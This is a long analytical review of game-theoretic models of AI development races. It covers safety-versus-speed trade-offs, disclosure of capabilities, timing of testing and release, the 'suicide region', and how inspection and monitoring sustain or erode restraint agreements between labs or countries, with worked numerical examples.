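Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that more decisive races are riskier when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is zero anyway. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit of no luck than in the limit of pure luck. They also prove that unknown capabilities are always at least as safe as private ones, and that whether private or public information is safer depends on m. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and a spread of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above it.

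Under public information, the danger is concentrated in close races, where the incentive to cut corners disappears quickly as luck becomes more important. Under private information, a player never learns that its rival is out of the running, so a weak player keeps taking risks as luck increases. More luck also improves the weak player's chance of winning.

With m at 6 and a spread of 1.44, the average gap in capability is 0.48, and a player with that lead would win about 95 percent of the time if both tested equally. So public information can be the safer option even when luck rarely overturns a typical lead. But this result comes from one pair of values, an enmity of 0.9 and a spread of 1.44, and the pair is unusual because the 2016 formulas give almost exactly the same risk, 0.495, under private and public information. The extra danger of public information in this simulation therefore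 nearly disappears again as luck goes to zero, which would not happen at a larger spread.

The article also states a condition for public information to be riskier in a race without luck, and this condition seems to contain a slip. As published online in 2023, it requires μ to be above ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), writing e for the article's η. The 2016 formulas give a square instead of a cube:

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e), for μ ≥ 1 + e.

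When e is 1 and μ is 2, the risk is 0.333 with private information and 0.417 with public information. The version with the cube gets this case wrong, because it makes public information riskier only when μ is above 3. Under either version, public information becomes riskier at any positive enmity once μ is large enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues were partly responding to the behavior of AI labs, which regularly published their capabilities results and still invested in safety. They say this contradicts the predictions of the 2016 model. The labs' behavior is weak evidence, though, because nobody knows how much they would have invested in safety if they had kept their results secret. The claim that disclosure helps early in a race, when progress is uncertain, rests mainly on Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model and a few historical cases.

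### When the loser's system can also cause a disaster

In the 2016 model, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's, defining overall safety as a weighted average in which the winner's weight, γ, lies between 0.5 and 1. Safety then falls in the unknown case, and in their simulations risk also rises under private and public information.

In the unknown case without luck, the equilibrium safety level is μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e), where e is enmity. With e at 1 and μ at 2, both players choose full safety when only the winner's safety counts, and 0.5 when the two players' safety counts equally. At this level of enmity, a player gains nothing from a rival's safe win, so it gets no benefit from making that win safer through its own testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect and compare it to pollution, where a country bears the full cost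 of its own cuts but shares the benefit.

An opposite effect appears among weak players. When enmity is below 1, a weak player that expects to lose has some reason to test, since its safety still affects what it gets if the rival wins. The riskiest players are then moderately strong ones, who are more likely to win than weak ones.

These results depend on the weights adding up to one, so that giving more weight to the loser's tests means giving less to the winner's. If either system could cause a disaster on its own, however, both would have to be safe, and the probability of that would be the product of their safety levels. In the unknown case without luck, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ(2 − e)/(2e), which is never lower than in the original model. The overall risk can still go up, because two systems can fail. At e = 1 and μ = 1, each player chooses a safety level of 0.5 as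 before, but the risk rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Policymakers would need to know which kind of danger they face to decide whether to worry more about the leading developers or those behind them.

### The number of firms and their resources

These models assign capability at random, but firms have budgets and can choose how to divide them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. The benefit that extra teams can bring in the 2016 model seems to be absent here, because dividing a pool does not produce a stronger winner.

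The paper also finds that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris (2026) account that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. A developer whose withdrawal would make no one safer, as in the earlier example, is in the same position.

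The effect of extra resources on safety also changes at that critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of them on safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are only a few developers. The authors suggest limiting the number of competitors, then giving the rest enough room to work on safety as well as speed.

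Other models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk-taking. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players choose how far to take an activity that threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that adding labs makes each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, the labs may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Whether a new entrant makes the industry safer therefore depends on how the danger adds up across firms, an empirical question that these models leave open.

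The models also differ on what one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm's competitors should slow down too if it can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partly, and a rule that binds every lab achieves much more. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided.

Gan finds that if every lab published its findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. This doesn't contradict the 2016 warning about information, because the two models involve different kinds of openness. In Gan's model, publishing gives rivals the capability itself, so no lab can get ahead. In the 2016 model, public information only tells a team where its rivals stand and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Anyone arguing for or against "openness" in AI should make clear which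 kind they mean.

### How much depends on the other assumptions

The trade-off between safety and speed is linear in both the 2016 model and its extension, so each step toward full safety costs the same amount of speed. Real tests may not work like that. The first few might find most of the faults with little delay, while the last ones take a long time. Suppose then that a safety level of s costs s² points of score. Full safety still costs one point, but partial safety is cheaper. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and no luck, the safety levels become:

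- √(μ/4) if capabilities are unknown, because a cut of ε now adds 2sε to a team's score.
- √(x/3) under private information.
- √Δ under public information.

At a spread of 2, the risks are:

| Cost of safety level s | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| s² | 0.293 | 0.347 | 0.283 |

Public information goes from the most dangerous case to the safest, although nothing else has changed and there is still no luck. Even a small lead now allows a good deal of testing, since a leader 0.2 ahead can reach a safety level of 0.45. Teams that know nothing no longer choose full safety, because skipping the last few tests gains them a lot of speed. The claims that ignorance is safest and that knowing about rivals is hazardous at high enmity therefore depend on the shape of this trade-off as well as on luck.

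The model also assumes that each team knows the distribution of its rivals' capabilities. Under private information, a team's mistake about the top of the range, μ, does not affect its choice of safety level, since the rule x/(1 + e) does not contain μ. A mistake about how common strong rivals are matters more. If both teams believe that a rival is weaker than x with probability (x/μ)² instead of the true x/μ, the rule becomes x/(1 + 2e). With e at 1 and μ at 2, safety falls by a third and the risk of disaster rises from 0.333 to 0.556. A general belief that the competition is strong is therefore enough to cause a perceived race, even if no team is mistaken about a particular rival.

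The teams may also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state's view of this is private, and a careful state lowers its safety when it faces a rival that minds disaster less. They apply this to democracies racing autocracies, on the grounds that democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Battlefield casualties are very different from a technological disaster, so the result about careful and careless rivals is more convincing than its application to democracies and autocracies.

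None of these models lets a team reveal its capability or spy on a rival, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Whether teams would want to disclose depends on the race. If two teams each knew their own capability and were asked to agree that both make it public, teams of every capability would expect to gain in the race with e at 0.5 and μ at 1. With e at 1 and μ at 2, no team would gain, and those with a capability above 1 would lose. Of these two races, the teams would favor disclosure only in the one it makes safer. A team deciding whether to disclose on its own would face a harder problem, because its rival could draw conclusions from its silence.

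In the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety only once. They justify this by imagining that the teams reduce safety a little at a time, in response to each other, until they reach the equilibrium. But a race with many steps can turn out differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between the players raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low, whereas in the 2016 model a larger known gap never raises the risk. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let firms choose when to deploy. They find that competition can push firms to deploy too early, but that a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments.

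## Timing models of when to end testing and release

In the one-shot models, a team commits to a safety level once. A real developer can decide each week whether to keep testing or release, and it can watch its rival in the meantime. Economists model such decisions as timing games, in which each player chooses when to act (here, when to release a system). If acting first brings an advantage, they call it a preemption game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that "stops" gives up further development, and each firm may prefer that its rival stop first.

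### Testing against the clock

The numbers in this example are an illustration. After t months of testing, a system is safe with probability 1 − exp(−kt), where k measures how quickly testing removes faults. With k at 0.5, the system is safe with a probability of 39 percent after one month, 63 percent after two and 92 percent after five. The developer thinks that its rival will release at a rate of h per month, so it expects to be still unbeaten after t months with probability exp(−ht). Being beaten pays nothing, and neither does releasing a system that fails. The developer's chance of winning safely is then

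exp(−ht) × (1 − exp(−kt)).

A little more testing raises the safety level at a rate of k·exp(−kt). It also exposes the developer, at a rate of h, to losing everything it has achieved so far, which is worth 1 − exp(−kt). The developer should release when the two are equal, which gives

t* = (1/k) ln(1 + k/h).

The probability that the released system fails is h/(k + h).

| Perceived rate h (k = 0.5) | Months of testing | Probability of failure |
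|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 50% |

The size of the prize does not appear in the formula because a larger prize increases the loss from being beaten and the loss from a failed release in the same proportion.

The rate h is the developer's estimate, and in a perceived race it is too high. If the true rate is 0.05 but the developer believes it is 0.25, it releases after 2.2 months instead of 4.8, and its chance of winning safely falls from 72 percent to 60 percent. This mistake harms the developer as well as everyone else. If the true rate is 0.25 but the developer believes it is 0.05, its chance of winning safely falls from 38 percent to 27 percent, because it tests for longer and usually loses the race.

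### When each side can see that the other is ready

So far h has been only the developer's belief about the rival's behavior. In equilibrium, that belief must match what the rival does, and the rival is making the same calculation.

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied firms that decide when to adopt a new technology and can observe each other's moves. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt has an advantage. They showed that there is always an equilibrium in which competition to be first leaves the first adopter with no more profit than a later one.

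To apply the same logic to the testing example, suppose both developers finish building their systems on the same day and both know it. If one plans to release after five months, the other can release a day earlier, with almost the same safety level, and win. The first developer would then want to release a day before that, and this undercutting continues until neither tests at all. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) similarly shows that, in its own model, players who are known to have started together do not wait at all and gain nothing from the race.

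### A hidden breakthrough

The rest of their paper, which a journal published in revised form in 2017, drops that assumption. It models academic research, where each of two researchers has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret. Each then decides how long to let the idea mature before publishing, and whoever publishes first gets all the credit. Their opening example is Darwin, who wanted to write a complete account of natural selection but settled on a short sketch in 1858 when he learned that Wallace had reached the same idea.

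A researcher in this model doesn't know whether she has a competitor until she has already lost, and this prevents the undercutting. Publishing a day earlier gains her an advantage only if a rival was about to publish that day, which is unlikely. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium, in which each researcher publishes when the proportional gain from letting her work mature a little longer equals the probability that her rival publishes in that time.

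This is the rule from the testing example, and it shows where h comes from. Let breakthroughs mean finished but untested systems, and let them arrive at a constant rate. In equilibrium every developer then tests for the same length of time, so releases arrive at the same rate as breakthroughs, only later. The perceived rate h is simply the rival's breakthrough rate. (Their theorem also requires that waiting eventually becomes costly. If the value of a release falls by 1 percent a month, a developer without rivals tests for 7.9 months, and two developers with an h of 0.25 test for 2.1.)

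Since both developers test for the same length of time, the one with the earlier breakthrough always wins. If both tested for 4.8 months instead of 2.2, each race would have the same winner, but the winner's system would fail 9 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. However, a developer that tests for longer while its rival does not will sometimes lose a race it would otherwise have won.

The breakthrough rate may also change over time. If it rises, later breakthroughs mature for less time. Suppose the rate is 0.05 a month for the first year and 0.25 afterward. In the testing example, the equilibrium condition then gives 4.8 months of testing for a developer that breaks through at the start, 4.0 months for one that does so in month 9, and 2.9 months for one that does so in month 11. Developers that break through after the first year all test for 2.2 months. Testing shortens before the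 rate rises because the rivals that matter to a developer are those that break through soon after it does. If the rate falls over time, later breakthroughs mature for longer.

When the players have different breakthrough rates, Bobtcheff and colleagues call the faster one the hare and the slower one the tortoise. The hare always lets its ideas mature for longer, since its rival is slower. Widening the gap makes the tortoise more afraid of being beaten, so it publishes sooner, which lowers the quality of its work and in some cases the hare's too. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest this may help explain why American mathematicians' papers got fewer citations after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s.

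Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that players who get better at making discoveries mature them for less time, while players whose projects have more room to grow mature them for longer. Better testing tools can shorten testing. In the example, doubling k to 1 at an h of 0.25 cuts testing from 2.2 months to 1.6, because faster tests use up the possible improvement sooner. The probability of failure still falls, from 33 percent to 20 percent.

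Tests may also reveal a danger without removing it. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models two players who can secretly buy information before choosing between a safe action and a risky one that favors whoever takes it first. Depending on the players' initial beliefs, gathering information can encourage or discourage the other player from doing the same. A developer therefore does not always have reason to test for longer when a rival does.

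### What a rival's silence means

With a constant breakthrough rate, a rival's silence does not change the risk that it will release next month. But a developer that reaches its planned release date before its rival releases knows that it broke through first, because in equilibrium a rival with an earlier breakthrough would already have released.

In other models, players worry more the longer a rival stays silent. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms whose inventions improve in random steps that each firm keeps secret. Research costs money for as long as it continues, and either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has.

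One patent-race model has equilibria in which each firm patents once its invention reaches a threshold value, and this threshold falls over time. A firm whose rival has not yet patented knows only that the rival's invention is still below the threshold. But the rival has had longer to improve it, so it is probably close. In the long run, each firm acts as if its rival's next improvement will end the race, so it patents an invention it would have considered too poor at the start.

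As a simpler example, suppose a rival needs two improvements before it can release, and they arrive at a rate of 0.2 a month. If it hasn't released after 5 months, there is a 50 percent chance that it needs only one more improvement. After 20 months without a release, that chance is 80 percent, and the perceived rate h has risen from 0.10 to 0.16 a month.

When a developer is unsure whether it has a rival, each month without a rival release makes it less likely that one exists. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance of a secret competitor that would release at a rate of 0.25 a month, six months without a release lowers that chance to 18 percent. The expected monthly rate of a rival release, h, falls from 0.125 to about 0.05.

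Both effects can operate at once. If the rival that needs two improvements also has only a 50 percent chance of existing, h rises for about six months, peaks at 0.044 and then falls to 0.013 by month 20. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, likewise find that competitive pressure doesn't move steadily in one direction when rivals enter a race secretly. Whether a rival's silence is a reason to hurry or to wait therefore depends on what the developer was unsure about at the start. A long silence should make a developer more worried if it knows its rival is well funded and hard at work, but less worried if it is reacting to a rumor.

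### Would openness lengthen testing?

Hopenhayn and Squintani compare their race, in which progress is secret, with one in which each firm can see the other's invention improve. The open race ends sooner on average. In the secret race, the invention value at which a firm stops falls over time, reaching its lowest level only in the long run. In the open race, even in the most patient equilibrium, firms stop by the time their inventions reach that level on average. They conclude that secrecy slows patenting and that spying speeds it up.

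This seems to support keeping capabilities secret, but it depends on the model's assumption that a firm far behind can still patent whatever it has and end the race. Seeing that a rival is behind is therefore little reassurance. A developer without a working system cannot end the race this way.

Suppose instead that breakthroughs in the testing example become public. The developer that breaks through first can test without any risk of being beaten to release until its rival also has a system. It must then release at once to avoid the undercutting described above. The wait for the rival averages four months when h is 0.25, compared with 2.2 months of testing under secrecy, but the average probability of failure is still h/(k + h), or 33 percent. The outcome is much less predictable, however, because some developers get a long time to test and others almost none. More than a fifth would release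 after less than a month, with a failure probability above 60 percent.

Some of Hopenhayn and Squintani's other results are also hard to apply to safety testing, because they depend on the assumption that the loser never benefits from the winner having a better invention. This is reasonable for patents, but if "better" means safer, the loser does benefit unless its enmity is 1.

Their more useful finding is that stronger patent rights, which increase the prize, can lead firms to delay patenting when research is costly compared with developing the finished invention. This is because stronger rights also raise the value of waiting for further improvements.

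They also consider a team that pools its information and shares the proceeds. If the winner's invention doesn't affect the loser's payoff, the team always waits longer than the rivals would. Secrecy then benefits the rivals by making them wait longer, though still not as long as the team would.

### Waiting to learn before deploying

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state either waits to understand the technology better or chooses a version to deploy. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. They compare this tradeoff to President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made both a fast response and an accidental war more likely.

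Stafford and colleagues model the race as a stochastic game. In the standard form of such games, both players see the current state, which here includes how much each side knows, so the results apply to laggards that know they are behind. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very far behind, it waits and deploys a risky version only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. The danger falls if the laggard draws level.

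These results are harder to use when a developer can't see whether it is ahead or behind. A laggard that wrongly thinks it is level may wait when it would otherwise have gambled, and a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind may gamble needlessly. The draft's division between patient and desperate laggards would probably be less sharp, though nobody can say by how much without solving that version of the game.

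Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. This happens when a state responds to the improvement by deploying a more capable and more dangerous version that it had been avoiding. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high.

A weaker form of this effect occurred in the testing example when k doubled. The probability of failure fell to 20 percent, but it would have fallen to 11 percent if the developer had kept testing for 2.2 months. The improvement still helps overall because the developer cannot switch to a more dangerous version.

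### The "suicide region"

If a disaster would harm everyone, it seems that a bad enough disaster should make everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states race to deploy AGI, and the longer they wait, the safer it is, following the same curve as in the testing example. The system is worth V to the state that deploys it safely, deployment costs I, and a disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything and s is the safety level, the payoffs are:

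- sV − (1 − s)D − I for the state that deploys.
- −(1 − s)D for the other state.

The expected cost of disaster is the same whether a state deploys or is beaten, so it cancels when the two are compared. Deploying is therefore better than being beaten whenever V is above I/s, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a loss.

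When s is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Doubling D raises the upper end to 62.5 but leaves the lower end at 12.5, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys. The second payoff is for a state whose rival immediately deploys an equally unsafe system. If V is 25, deploying is worth −10, being beaten is worth −20, and both states get 0 if neither deploys. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, as in an assurance game. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint is stable when the expected loss from disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that the study describes the choice before a race begins, and takes the rival's acceleration as given once the race is under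 way.

A better defense of the result is that restraint at a V of 25 has to last until deployment becomes worthwhile, and if both states can predict when that will be, each will want to deploy just before the other. This undercutting brings them back to the lower end of the region. The defense requires each state to know how far along the other is. Tan names uncertainty about a rival's progress as a primary cause of early deployment, but neither threshold includes it. If progress were hidden, the undercutting would be incomplete and the size of the disaster would matter again.

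Tan makes a similar point about monitoring, though informally. Reliable evidence that a rival is years away lets the leader keep testing, even inside the suicide region, but evidence that the rival is about to finish can provoke a sprint. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize. In the example with a D of 100, giving the loser 40 percent of the prize raises the lower threshold to 62.5, the value at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. A liability of 2D, posted in advance and forfeited if a state deploys without independent safety certification, would have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

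### Fear of the rival's haste

The testing example can include shared harm too. Suppose the rival's system, if it comes first, is safe with probability q, and the payoffs are those of the one-shot models, with enmity e. Being beaten is now less costly, because the developer still gets (1 − e)q on average. Balancing the gain from more testing against this smaller loss gives a probability of failure of

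[h/(k + h)] × [1 − (1 − e)q].

With k at 0.5, h at 0.25 and an enmity of 0.2, the developer's belief about its rival's safety has a large effect:

| Rival's safety level q | Months of testing | Developer's probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.1 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 28% |

A developer that thinks its rival is careless shortens its own tests, even if it doesn't care about glory and doesn't expect the rival to release any sooner. At an enmity of 1, the developer tests for 2.2 months regardless of how careful it thinks the rival is.

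Fear of a worse disaster has the opposite effect. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −D, the game is the same as one with an enmity e of 1/(1 + D), because the gap between winning and losing matters less when both are far better than disaster. For two developers that behave alike, the probability of failure becomes he/(k + he). It is 33 percent when D is 0, 20 percent when D is 1 and about 5 percent when D is 9. D cancels out in Tan's model but not here, because a developer that waits has some chance of finishing its tests before the rival moves. As h grows, this chance disappears and developers lose most of their caution.

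Tan calls the extra incentive to beat a careless rival the "saviour premium". Stafford and colleagues also allow for states that deploy early to prevent a rival from cutting corners. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified moving fast by claiming to be more careful or better intentioned than their rivals, though these claims can't all be true.

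Suppose two developers care only about avoiding disaster, and each believes that the other's system has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. Each tests for 2.6 months and releases with a 27 percent chance of failure, because it believes this is safer than leaving the release to the other. If each had known that the other shared this goal, both would have kept testing until almost no risk remained.

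Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows what could happen, would not slow the race and might speed it up. By the reasoning here, a warning shot would lengthen testing if it convinced both developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but shorten testing if each mainly concluded that the other's systems were unsafe. If that conclusion were wrong, they would have little chance to correct it in time, because in these models a developer sees nothing of its rival's work before release.

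## Models of restraint agreements and cheating

Two developers that cannot rely on each other could agree to test fully or to slow down, but neither would see everything its rival was doing when deciding whether to keep the agreement.

### When keeping an agreement pays

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where enmity was 0.6, each developer gained by cutting tests against a rival that tested. Its payoffs were:

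- K = 0.665 if both keep the agreement.
- B = 0.80 if it alone breaks the agreement and its rival never finds out.
- R = 0.56 if both cut their tests in an open race.

Suppose the rival discovers cheating with probability q and responds by cutting its own tests. Cheating is then worth (1 − q)B + qR, so a developer keeps the agreement if

q ≥ (B − K)/(B − R).

The numerator is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is what a cheater loses when its rival finds out. With these numbers, q has to be at least 56 percent.

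This assumes that the two start the open race level. A cheat that has had months to itself starts it ahead. If that lead is worth L to the cheat, and discovery also brings a penalty F, the condition becomes

q ≥ (B − K)/(B − R − L + F).

Suppose that both developers are still far from release, that each month of cheating puts the cheater one month ahead, and that each month of lead multiplies the cheater's odds of winning by 1.25. After four months, the cheater's chance of winning the open race has risen from 50 to 71 percent, which makes L about 0.10. The table shows how likely discovery must be.

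| Months of cheating before the rival responds | No penalty | Penalty of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 40% |
| 2 | 72% | 47% |
| 4 | 97% | 56% |
| 6 | Not enough at 100% | 68% |

Without a penalty, cheating pays after about 4.2 months even if discovery is certain. The delay includes the time the rival needs to restart its own program as well as the time it needs to notice.

Private information makes the condition harder to apply. If a developer's enmity is secretly 0.9 instead of 0.6, the chance of immediate discovery has to be 77 percent instead of 56, so inspections designed for an average rival would not deter it. The size of L is also hidden if a rival conceals how fast it can advance.

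### Why inspections and cheating are both random

So far q has been fixed, but someone has to pay for inspections and decide when to make them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the study of this problem to arms control work in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) lists the inspector's aims as deterring violations and, failing that, detecting them soon and with high probability.

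In the developers' case, the rival is the inspector. Neither side can be predictable in equilibrium, because the rival wouldn't spend resources on inspecting if it were sure that the developer was complying, and the developer would cheat if it were sure that nobody would inspect.

Suppose an inspection costs the rival 0.012 and always finds cheating before the cheat has built a lead. In equilibrium:

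- The rival inspects with a probability of 56 percent, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the developer.
- The developer cheats with a probability of 5 percent. Discovering a cheat raises the rival's payoff from 0.32 to 0.56, so an inspection is worth 0.24 × 5 percent, or 0.012, which is exactly what it costs.

A penalty of 0.10 for cheating would reduce inspections to 40 percent but leave cheating at 5 percent, because the rate of cheating depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the rate of cheating.

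The result changes if the rival can publicly commit to a plan. If it promises to inspect with a probability of 57 percent and the developer believes it, the developer complies. The rival's payoff rises from 0.648 to 0.658, although it inspects about as often as before. Avenhaus and colleagues call this kind of commitment "leadership". The rival should announce the probability of an inspection but not the date, because a developer that knew the date could safely cheat at other times. A book chapter, *Inspector Leadership*, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of real cases.

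Inspectors may also have a limited number of visits. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in two months, and a cheat gains 1 if undetected and loses 1 if discovered. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability one-third. A higher probability would leave the second month unguarded too often, and a lower one would make cheating in the first month attractive. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies longer versions with several visits. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as visits remain, so deterrence can end before the agreement does.

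### False alarms

An inspection may also lead to a false accusation against a developer. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of a statistical test, which can miss a violation or indicate one that did not happen.

Suppose inspections are free, detect 90 percent of cheating and raise a false alarm about 10 percent of compliant developers. If a developer always complied, every alarm about it would be false. A rival that understood this would ignore the alarms, and the developer could then cheat without consequence.

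After an alarm, the rival gets 0.56 if it restarts the race. If it keeps to the agreement, it gets 0.665 when the alarm is false and 0.32 when it is genuine. It should therefore restart only if the alarm is at least 30 percent likely to be genuine. In equilibrium, the developer cheats 4.6 percent of the time, just often enough to make an alarm about 30 percent likely to be genuine, and the rival restarts after about two-thirds of alarms. If only 2 percent of compliant developers set off an alarm, cheating falls to about 1 percent. If there are no false alarms, nobody cheats, because the rival would know that any alarm was genuine and would restart the race.

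Commitment helps here too. If the rival commits to restarting after slightly more than two-thirds of alarms, the developer always complies, but the agreement still collapses into a race about 7 percent of the time even though no one has cheated. Both sides would gain from better tests, as *Inspector Leadership* also points out.

Competitors can help detect cheating. In *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing*, two rivals compete for a prize and a controller checks them afterward. If the controller first asks the loser whether the winner cheated, and tests the winner only if the loser accuses it, there is less cheating and the controller needs fewer tests. Only a loser that also cheated makes an accusation. This method would be of limited use in a race to a dangerous technology, because the accusation comes after the winner has finished.

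### How growing computing power erodes an agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the compliance condition to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Gan assumes that one country is six months ahead of the other. Both freeze their AI capabilities but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume development.

If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader, although it is only six months behind. This is because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and restart.

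Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for successful cheating, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. By the formula above, cheating must be discovered in time with a probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of λ per month and the leader has w months to respond, the probability of a finding in time is 1 − exp(−λw). The condition is then

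λ ≥ (1/w) × ln[(B − R)/(K − R)].

When w is 12, this requires only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

However, Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can advance faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring.

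At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, because each gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race. That rate deters cheating only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

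| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

These dates come from invented payoffs and costs, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is better supported, since it depends only on capabilities staying frozen while computing power grows. In this model, an agreement that also froze the computing power available for secret research would stop the effect, but inspectors would then have to keep count of the chips.

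At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated at the start of the pause would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent would require monitoring that yields 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Deterrence could therefore fail if a country values winning more than its rival supposes.

The model assumes that a country can hide its cheating but not its capability, and Gan's variations show how much this assumption matters. In one variation, the follower gets 41 percent of its progress from copying instead of 81 percent and does more research of its own. When the pause begins, it is still six months behind and advancing at the same speed, so from the outside it could look just like the original follower. But it would catch a paused leader in 7.6 months, and the agreement could hold only until month 2.5. A leader that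 mistook it for the original follower would expect the agreement to hold for a year and a half.

Agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement never holds. If the countries are also equal in capability, the agreement can last until month 12.4 when a cheating country needs a 12-month lead to be decisive, but it cannot start when a six-month lead is enough.

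Two other assumptions affect the result. Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is true, which leaves out false alarms, and that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. But in the paper's simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first, so the model fits a race in which even a temporary lead is valuable. The monitoring cost covers resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

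### The gain from speeding up

Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines why commercial AI labs go so fast without an agreement. It models three identical labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs have no private capabilities, and their arrival dates follow from their choices.

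The value of a month is the reduction in the total hazard if every lab takes one month longer. A common rule that slows all three labs is worth extending as long as this value exceeds the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. A lab that slows down alone reduces the hazard by only a third as much. It also falls behind in the contest for commercial leadership, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent for each month of delay. It therefore slows down only if the value of a month is at least 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 percent.

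The gap between 0.25 and 8.3 percent has two causes. One is the hazard externality, meaning that each lab counts only its own part of the hazard. The other is the contest. The results change as follows when Gan removes them (the 37 months come from applying the paper's formula):

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
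| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
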